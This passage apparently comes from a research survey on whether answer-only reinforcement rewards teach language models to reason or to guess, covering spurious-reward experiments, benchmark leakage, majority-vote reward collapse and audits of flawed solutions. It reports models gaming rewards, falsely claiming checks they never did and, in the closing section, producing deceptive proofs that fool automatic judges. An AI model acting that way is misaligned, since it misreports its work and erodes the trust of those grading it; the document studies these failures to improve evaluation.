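A model can also guess late in its chain of thought. The model that Arora and colleagues quote guessed 2 only after getting stuck. If it had no strong preference for 2 until then, its forced answers would vary when the reasoning was cut before the guess and match the final answer when it was cut afterwards. The truncation test would then show that the answer depended on the chain of thought, even though the model had not derived the answer.

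CIR can be high for a guess of this kind. Suppose a model picks an integer from −10 to 10 at random and writes it down nine tenths of the way through its response. A forced answer has a 1 in 21 chance of matching the final answer before that point, and always matches after it. CIR is then about 0.77, higher than the 0.5 for the derivation that reached its answer halfway. TRACE would give the response a low score, as it would for an honest solution. Methods that look for early answers therefore catch a policy that always answers "2" more easily than one that tries to solve the problem first and guesses afterwards.

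A related problem is that models can copy an answer stated in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems after corrupting the last third of each. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points without that line. When the steps were correct but the last line gave a wrong answer, the accuracy of several 7-billion-parameter models dropped to almost zero, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

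These models were reading solutions that Garcia supplied, and they mostly copied the stated answer. A researcher who saw only the 76-point drop might wrongly conclude that the last steps contained the crucial calculation. When the models wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5% of the answers were fixed early, which suggests that the reasoning did help them find the answer. Garcia recommends first checking how well the model does with the question alone, and then how the result changes with the position of the answer in the text.

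Cutting text also removes tokens that the model may have been using for computation the words don't express. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this internalised reasoning, and distinguishes it from post-hoc reasoning, where the answer was fixed at or near the start and the text had no effect on it. Truncation would make a model fail whether it needed the words themselves or only the extra tokens. Lanham and colleagues tested for this with rows of dots, but their negative result comes from a single model in 2023.

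### Changing a number in the question

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to separate memory from unwritten computation. They first ran truncation tests on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and recorded whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text before each cut. On grade-school problems in English, the largest model was often right before it had written the answer, but on AIME problems it almost never was. The area under its accuracy curve was 0.75 for the grade-school problems and 0.18 for AIME.

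The AIME problems are harder to solve and their answers are harder to guess, so less silent computation and less successful guessing could both have contributed to the difference.

Liu and colleagues then took the grade-school problems that a model had solved without any reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each, intending to make the old answer wrong, and again asked for ten answers without reasoning. For English problems, the old answer came up on 31% of the altered problems with the smallest model, 27% with the middle one and 32% with the largest. When the models could reason first, the rates were 25%, 16% and 20%. About a tenth of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged, so these figures overstate how often the models were remembering.

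Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing any numbers. Without reasoning, the models still solved 70% to 86% of the English versions within ten attempts. They conclude that the models mostly recalculated the answers instead of recalling them.

That is plausible, but the edited problems support it less than they could. Their scores measure only how often the models repeated the old answer, not how often they found the new one, so a model that guessed another number would look the same as one that recalculated. Repeated old answers could also come from an answer prior rather than memory, especially with ten attempts. To separate these explanations, an experiment must score the new answers and control how common they are, so it helps to combine truncation with problems whose answers follow a different distribution.

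## Experiments that change the reward

Another way to find out what training adds is to keep the problems but replace the reward, for example with a coin toss that gives each rollout 1 or 0. Derivations and guesses then both earn 1 half the time, so s_D − s_G in the earlier formula is zero and training should favour neither. If the policy's test score still rises, it cannot have learned from the reward which answers or methods are right. The gain probably comes from something the model could already do, such as a useful habit, the expected answer format or the recall of solutions it had seen. A similar rise after training that rewards correct answers would then be weak evidence that the policy had learned to reason from its reward.

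### Random, wrong and true rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this experiment with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The paper compared five rewards by the model's accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before this training.

| A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
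| it matches a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss says so | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer of any kind | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewards based on the true answers. The score also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. Only a chance of zero left the model unchanged, because GRPO learns from differences between rewards and every answer then received the same reward.

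Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers produced a gain because many of the wrong labels were close to the right ones, so a response could earn the reward with largely correct reasoning. The gain from rewards assigned by coin toss is harder to understand because this explanation does not apply to it.

Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards. By contrast, even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

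### Old habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of responses.

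The habit of using Python can be strengthened without any training. When Shao and colleagues forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. This increase was 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening cut the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 8.2%. Python use doesn't explain all the gains from training, however. When responses containing Python could no longer earn a reward, rewarding boxed answers stopped improving the score, but rewarding wrong answers still improved it on MATH-500.

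Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards could strengthen a habit through clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping keeps these from changing the policy too much. For each token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the rollout. With the usual limit of 20%, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once r exceeds 1.2 and stops lowering it once r is below 0.8. If rewards are random, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while r is between those limits, but only downward pushes remain above 1.2 and only upward ones below 0.8.

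Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down, but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. If a token starts at 0.5, clipping pushes it down when it rises above 0.6 and up when it falls below 0.4. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to write should become more likely.

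When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in June 2025 but presented clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They repeated the experiment on the same model and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the clipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times smaller than the rest. The clipped part could still matter, because with random rewards the rest is noise that averages out, while a small push in a constant direction can add up. The runs without clipping are better evidence, but both groups found that results varied a lot between such runs.

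Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a total push of n(G − n)/G, before division by the standard deviation. With random rewards, the push is lower by that amount on average, which makes it zero. With 12 correct rollouts out of 16, both the push from true rewards and the average loss are 3. The variation around that average is smaller when most rollouts are correct, so the formula explains why training is steadier in that case. But it does not explain why accuracy should rise, since the average push is zero.

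Their experiments do show that the effect is not unique to Qwen-Math. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, though training broke down around step 150. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains. The mechanism remains unsettled, but under either explanation the random rewards taught the models no mathematics.

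### Benchmark problems the model had seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen was recalling the test problems. They devised two measures of leakage, both of which start by giving a model only the first part of a problem:

- The partial-prompt completion rate is how often the model reproduces the missing text. Wu and colleagues count exact matches and also score partial overlap.
- The partial-prompt answer accuracy is how often the continuation contains the correct answer to the original problem.

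A Qwen2.5 model was given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the MATH-500 problem that starts with them, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Given the same words, a Llama model made up a different question about divisors.

The next table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

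| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen models, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%.

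The completion rate is a better test of memory than answer accuracy, because accuracy can include lucky guesses, while a preference for common answers cannot reproduce the missing half of a question. Llama's 2.4% accuracy is about what a policy would score by answering "2" to every MATH problem. Qwen's 53.6% is far too high for that, so it must have seen many of these problems before.

Shao and colleagues' results fit this account. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 points for rewarding true answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected, rewards not based on the true answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding true answers worked clearly better.

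Remembered problems do not explain all of the gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the question came in the company's official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without that format. A policy may therefore have improved by adapting to the prompt format.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, but lower probability to the text of problem and answer together. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one and found that layers 18 to 20 were especially important for recovering the correct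 answers. They could raise or lower the score on leaked benchmarks by scaling particular units in those layers.

Yan and colleagues' method is partly circular, because they treat a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model had learned to solve with code would also count. One of their two main benchmarks for studying leakage was Minerva-Math, where Wu and colleagues found almost no exact completions. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as a control without leaks. The same questions improved whether the reward was correct, wrong or random, so they tentatively attribute that gain to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

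### Rewards on fresh arithmetic

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new problems by computer. Each is an arithmetic expression built from integers between 0 and 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. They made 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 of each length for training and 300 for validation.

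Many answers are long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues replaced the usual 0 or 1 with a graded reward. If the model answers a and the correct value is b, it earns

1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily on both 5-step and 10-step problems, and passed the best reward the model had achieved in 16 attempts per problem before training. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers made training unstable and produced marginal gains at best, which faded on the longer problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that good answers scored low, performance quickly collapsed. Llama also improved with correct rewards, but did not pass the best reward it had achieved in 16 attempts before training.

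They also measured how much the wording of responses before training overlapped with the wording afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Problems | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.555 | 0.601 | 0.563 |
| 5-step arithmetic | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 10-step arithmetic | 0.193 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

Wu and colleagues take the high overlap on MATH-500 as a further sign of memorization. But responses to word problems may overlap more than strings of arithmetic do, even without memorization.

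The contrast between correct and random rewards is strong evidence that Qwen needed real information from the rewards to improve on these arithmetic problems. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because the arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in having no words to interpret and less room for choosing between methods.

The graded reward also gives credit for estimates. One 5-step problem is 45² − (94/6)/((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², which equals about 8586.0004. A policy that adds 45² and 81² and ignores the middle term answers 8586 and scores 0.9998. Even an answer that is 1% off scores 0.495. The steady rise could therefore include better estimation as well as better calculation. A preference for small integers would help little with answers like this one, so the experiment removed most of the benefit of an ordinary answer prior along with the leaks.

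### Separating elicitation from reward design

If part of a gain would have occurred with a worse reward, only the remainder can be credited to the answer key. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, splits the total gain into three parts:

- what the model gains from random rewards, compared with no training;
- what it gains on top of that if the reward goes to its own majority answer, which Gao calls elicitation because the model comes to give more consistently the answer it already favoured;
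- what true answers add beyond majority answers, which Gao credits to reward design because it requires knowing the right answers.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Rewarding majority answers raised the gain by 5.7 points, and rewarding answers that matched the answer key raised it by another 2.0, to 29.1. The OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, so this split depends heavily on the model.

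Gao studied that dependence in a simulation that represents each problem only by the chance that the model's most common answer is correct. When this chance was 20%, training on the majority answer scored 7.6 points lower than training on random rewards, and the true reward then added 26.9 points. When it was 80%, the majority answer scored 11.6 points higher than random rewards, and the true reward added only 0.7. Random rewards had no effect in the simulation, so the simulation cannot explain the largest part of Qwen's gain.

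Gao also tried the idea on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 24 GSM8K problems, without training the model. A single answer was right 35% of the time, the majority vote of six answers was right 46% of the time, and at least one of the six was right 71% of the time. Gao attributes the increase from 46% to 71% to reward design, but luck also contributes, because six attempts give a guesser more chances to be right.

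In the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend using random and other uninformative rewards as controls. In a study of guessing, such a control shows how much a score can rise when the policy cannot learn from the answer key which answers are common.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Shao and colleagues collected the majority answers once, before training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, recomputed them at each step. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem from the current policy, took the most common answer as the label and rewarded the rollouts that matched it. They used a training method similar to GRPO.

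When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on MATH or on past AIME problems, its accuracy on other contest problems rose about as much as it did with true answers. On DAPO-Math, accuracy also rose about as much at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every prompt with incoherent text and a boxed 1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed when trained on DAPO-Math.

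The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The reward encourages this, because if every rollout ends in 1, then 1 is always the majority answer and every rollout is rewarded. The answer no longer depends on the problem or the reasoning.

An answer prior could help start the collapse. When the policy cannot solve a problem, its 32 rollouts may end in many different wrong answers. If the policy guesses 1 in five of them and no other answer occurs more than twice, 1 becomes the label and training reinforces it. This would happen most often on hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that training on only the easiest third of DAPO-Math prevented the collapse for at least three passes through the data.

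### When self-generated rewards collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied how long the gains last with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tried five rewards based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers, and varied settings such as the number of rollouts. Nearly all runs improved at first and then got worse. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps.

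Over 600 steps with the majority-answer reward, training on 32 or 128 problems from DAPO-Math remained stable, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. They suggest that a model can adjust to a few problems separately, whereas training on many changes its behaviour in general.

That boundary probably varies between models. Shafayat et al. trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 AIME problems for ten passes without a collapse. He et al. conclude that the timing of collapse depends mainly on how often a model's initially favoured answers are correct.

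Their theory explains why the initial favourite matters. If p is the probability of the majority answer to a problem, one update can at most change it to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. With β = 1, a majority answer at 40% could rise to 64% after one update and 83% after two. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. If the majority answer to each problem stays the same, its probability approaches 1.

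This result predicts that the policy will settle on an answer to each problem, not that it will give the same answer to all of them. A policy could become certain of 2 on one problem and 57 on another, and be right about both. Shafayat and colleagues observed a more extreme outcome, in which their model gave a single answer to every prompt. The falling accuracy that He and colleagues measured does not by itself show that their models did the same.

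### Why a fixed answer key is different

The collapse shows that reinforcement learning can make a policy's answers stop depending on the problems. Training with an ordinary answer key may not have the same effect, because a constant answer scores very differently under the two rewards.

Suppose a policy tries to solve every problem, gets 40% right, and agrees with its own majority answer 60% of the time. Under the majority-answer reward, it earns 0.6 on average, and it could raise that to 1 by giving the same answer to every problem. Under a fixed answer key, it earns 0.4, and the same switch would reduce that to at most 0.0269 on MATH's training set, where no single answer is correct for more than 2.69% of problems.

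A comparison by Shafayat and colleagues supports this distinction. They stored majority answers from the untrained model and used them as fixed labels. Training remained stable and reached similar accuracy, even though some of the labels were wrong. Because the labels were fixed, the model was no longer rewarded for making every answer the same.

A fixed answer key can still reward narrower habits. For example, the policy could learn to always answer 2 on a kind of hard problem where that succeeds more often than deriving the answer, while it continues to derive answers elsewhere. The likely danger is therefore that the policy learns different guesses for different kinds of problem, which would be harder to notice than a boxed 1 after every prompt.

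A fixed key also cannot easily correct a policy that has already collapsed. If every rollout for a problem ends in 1, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO does not change the policy. The key discourages a constant answer only while the policy still sometimes gives a different one.

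## Audits: how often correct answers rest on bad solutions

If a policy guesses only on certain kinds of hard problem, its score will not show this. Another approach is to read the solutions and judge whether they justify their answers. Ren and colleagues did this for 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

They call a correct answer a solution hack if it bypasses the skill being tested. To decide, they check whether the shortcut replaced an essential step or only an incidental value, whether it bypassed the skill or exercised it in an unusual way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

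They sort hacks into five kinds and a remainder. The last column gives each kind's share of the hacks they found in mathematics.

| Kind | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula and checks or fits it instead of deriving it | 44.0% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer, often from memory, without ruling out others | 24.7% |
| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9.1% |
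| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates without showing that the list is complete | 7.2% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% |

Only answer guessing resembles guessing from an answer prior. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer, which sounds like reliance on a prior. Another model, asked for the longest closed tour of 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle, asserted that the maximum for 2m points is 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. A preference for common answers would not produce the result, 537,686.

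The shares for each kind of flaw are rough estimates. An expert and an early version of the automatic judge flagged the same 67 solutions, but they assigned the same kind of flaw only 48% of the time.

### Rates by difficulty and by model

The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook-level problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition covers only correct ones. The models also differ between levels, because only leading models attempted the easy problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The earlier formula for lucky successes would predict this rise with difficulty, since guesses matter most where reasoning rarely succeeds.

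The share of correct answers that the judge flagged is more relevant to reward. On the two harder levels combined, it ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. The table gives the percentages for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
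| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than Kimi-K3, but the judges accepted fewer of its solutions to those problems. A panel of Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged the solutions, and two votes were enough to flag one. Gemini's low rate of flagged solutions is partly due to this method. No model judged its own work, so the other two judges both had to agree to flag a Gemini solution, which can only reduce the number of flags.

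Models may also take shortcuts more often when answers are short and easy to check. An early version of the judge flagged 42% of solutions on the math part of Humanity's Last Exam, but 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas. A model can test integers one after another but cannot easily search through formulas. Ren and colleagues call this pattern suggestive. The benchmarks also differ in subject, and the final judge missed more hacks in physics than in mathematics.

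### How far to trust the flags

To check the panel, experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 293 solutions in the comparison, the experts considered 103 to be hacks, and the panel caught 63 of those. The panel also flagged 32 of the 190 that the experts considered clean.

The panel therefore agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with 65% if it had called every solution clean. It caught 61% of the hacks (its recall), and the experts confirmed 63 of its 95 flags (a precision of 66%). Only one expert labelled each solution, so it is unknown how often experts would disagree with each other.

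The experts' own rate, 103 out of 293 or 35.2%, is not an estimate of how common hacks are. Ren and colleagues deliberately overrepresented solutions that their first judge had flagged, to have enough hacks to study. The rate can be corrected with the formula

estimated rate = v · f + m · (1 − f),

where f is the share of all solutions that the first judge flagged, v the share of its flags that experts confirmed, and m the share of hacks among the solutions it passed. In mathematics, f was about 31% for the three models in the sample, v was 76.5% and m was 14.0%, which gives 33%. Ren and colleagues made the correction separately for each model and got about 37%. The uncorrected figure for mathematics was 45.9%.

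They describe all their published rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 solutions. But that balance depends on how common hacks are. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacks and the panel's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 61 and wrongly flag about 152 others, so the measured rate would be more than double the true rate. The false-flag rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions. Even so, the true rate could be lower than a low published rate such as Gemini's 8.2%.

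Some grading errors came from accepting a solution's statements without checking them. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The first judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

### Six primes and the value of a search

Whether a flagged solution counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what one wants to measure. One problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model reasoned that each prime must be close to the sixth root of N, about 200,162. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one product equaled N. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a local search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to elicit.

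They also object that the model only verified that its candidate matched the product, but that check is sufficient because every whole number has exactly one factorization into primes, so no other six primes can have the product N. The solution is complete, and the same method would work for a different N. A problem setter who wanted to test a particular technique has reason to withhold credit, but the model did not guess, since its answer depended on the number in the question and on its calculations.

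In another example, the model listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 of a self-referential sequence, guessed a closed form based on the golden ratio, and found that it fitted them. Many rules fit those six terms, so the check could not establish the answer. Numerical search and enumeration together make up only 16% of the hacks in mathematics, so most would remain even if every search counted as reasoning.

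Ren and colleagues also show that hacks differ from errors. They had a separate judge check 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions, all with correct answers, only for mistaken steps. It found no error in 15% of the hacked solutions and at least one in 53% of the clean ones.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If a model takes shortcuts because it cannot solve a problem properly, it should get fewer answers right when shortcuts are forbidden. Ren and colleagues tried four instructions that forbade shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline if any was a guess.

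In the main result, on hard math problems, the instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the share of answers that were correct and not flagged by the judge fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The model declined 27.3% of the problems. The instruction removed many shortcuts, but 6.0 of the 13.3 points of lost accuracy were a net loss of apparently sound answers that the judge would have accepted.

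The detailed results in the same paper are different. In mathematics, the strictest instruction lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 44.0%, but the share of answers that were correct and unflagged fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%, so such answers account for about 14% of the loss. In physics, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.2% and the correct, unflagged share fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so such answers account for most of the loss.

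A milder instruction explained how solutions would be graded and allowed exhaustive search where a problem called for it. Accuracy in mathematics barely changed, from 52.8% to 51.5%, while the share of answers that were correct and unflagged rose from 41.8% to 44.6%. This suggests that the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly, though they may only have presented their work better. The instructions and the judge were based on the same expert labels, so the instructions described what the judge would check.

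### Giving credit only for sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues, who proved that answer-only reward favours correct reasoning under certain conditions, also audited solutions from before and after training. They wanted to explain why the untrained model often catches up when both models get many attempts, even though training raises the chance that a single attempt is correct.

The usual measure is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. With many attempts, guessing becomes powerful. Someone who picks a random integer from 0 to 999 on an AIME problem has a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is also correct. If D of G sampled solutions pass both tests, then

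CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@K has the same formula, with D replaced by the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives four correct answers in 16 attempts, but only one has sound reasoning. Pass@4 is 73%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on DAPO-Math. The base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K and sometimes moved ahead, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because its problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The trained model showed little advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers.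 The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 extends the claim to programming.

The untrained model's bad solutions show that flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer in many ways. In one AIME 2024 problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola and its center at the origin, and the question asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960. It then used the wrong coordinates for a corner, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

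In another problem, each corner of an octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The numbers of colorings that work with zero to four blue corners are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, a total of 115 out of 256. The model's counts were 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46, which also add up to 115. The model may have memorized the total and produced counts to fit it, or the three errors may have cancelled by chance, as occasionally happens over a thousand attempts. An auditor can reject the solution without knowing which explanation is right.

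Wen and colleagues also tracked a training run, which reached about 44% on AIME 2024 rather than the 50% its recipe had achieved elsewhere. Among correct answers to training problems, the share with correct reasoning rose throughout the run but lagged behind accuracy. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder problems, too, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

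These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It graded each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They checked its verdicts by hand on some of the most difficult problems and found that at least one of these rules gave the right verdict for every solution they checked. This is a weak test, because whenever the three grades disagree, the strictest and most lenient rules give opposite verdicts, so one of them must be right. Wen and colleagues don't give an error rate comparable to those from Ren and colleagues' expert labels.

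More attempts also give the judge more chances to err. If a model produces 30 flawed solutions with the right answer and the judge has a 5% chance of accepting each, it accepts at least one 79% of the time. This would mostly raise the untrained model's score, so the true gap on AIME could be larger than reported. But the judge may also be biased toward the long, careful style that training encourages, which would exaggerate the gap.

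### Inequalities and expert-graded proofs

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap between answers and reasoning. Its benchmark, IneqMath, turns olympiad-style inequality proofs into short-answer questions that ask for either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. A solution must pass five judges. One checks the answer, and the other four look for unjustified generalization from examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and miscalculation.

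OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to 62.5% of the 200 test problems, but only 8.0% of its solutions passed. The corresponding figures were 71.5% and 6.0% for Grok 3 mini, and 37.0% and 21.0% for o3. These 2025 models were limited to 10,000 tokens per response, and some did much better with a higher limit.

Always giving the most common answer would score 18.0%, so blind guessing cannot explain most of o1's drop. Testing numerical examples explains it better. One training problem has positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1, and asks how (b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c compares with √a + √b + √c + 3. If all three numbers are 1, both sides equal 6. If they are 4, 1 and 1/4, the left side is 14.875 and the right side is 6.5. A model that stops there and answers "greater than or equal to" is correct, and has used the question rather than a prior, but it has not given the proof that the original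 problem was meant to elicit.

The five judges had an average F1 score of 0.93 against human labels on 80 solutions, although the miscalculation judge scored only 0.80. A single judge that assessed everything at once did poorly.

Human experts found smaller gaps on ordinary contest problems. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience graded 5,062 proofs by language models. On 112 problems with final answers, they graded only solutions whose answer was correct. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Models retried problems they got wrong, so the sample included problems they rarely solved, where a correct answer is more likely to be a fluke.

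Two graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both read. If each errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%. But most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and both graders can overlook the same error, so their real error rate may be higher.

Models now label their guesses more often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with exact-answer questions drawn from recent research papers. On the August 2026 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol labelled all its wrong answers as guesses. In a companion test, it never presented a false statement as proved, whereas the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. If these labels are reliable, counting the correct answers labelled as guesses would measure lucky guessing more directly than an outside judge can.

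### What fools a judge

Automatic judges often give too much credit to answers and proofs that look right. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts gave o3-mini's solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad an average of 0.9 points out of 42. When o3-mini graded the same solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave them 19.5. Another model, o4-mini, graded more like the experts but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

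Newer judges are better, but some are still too lenient. GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8% accuracy in *The Open Proof Corpus*. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes a student's solution that reaches the correct area but omits several required steps. An expert gave it 9 points out of 14, while Gemini marked it completely correct. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judges that identify a fatal error in a university-level proof and still give generous partial credit.

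In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) test judges with deceptive proofs, which a model produces by criticizing and revising its own proofs. If developers replaced answer-only reward with a judge's verdict, a policy might learn to do the same and earn reward for a convincing derivation around a guess.

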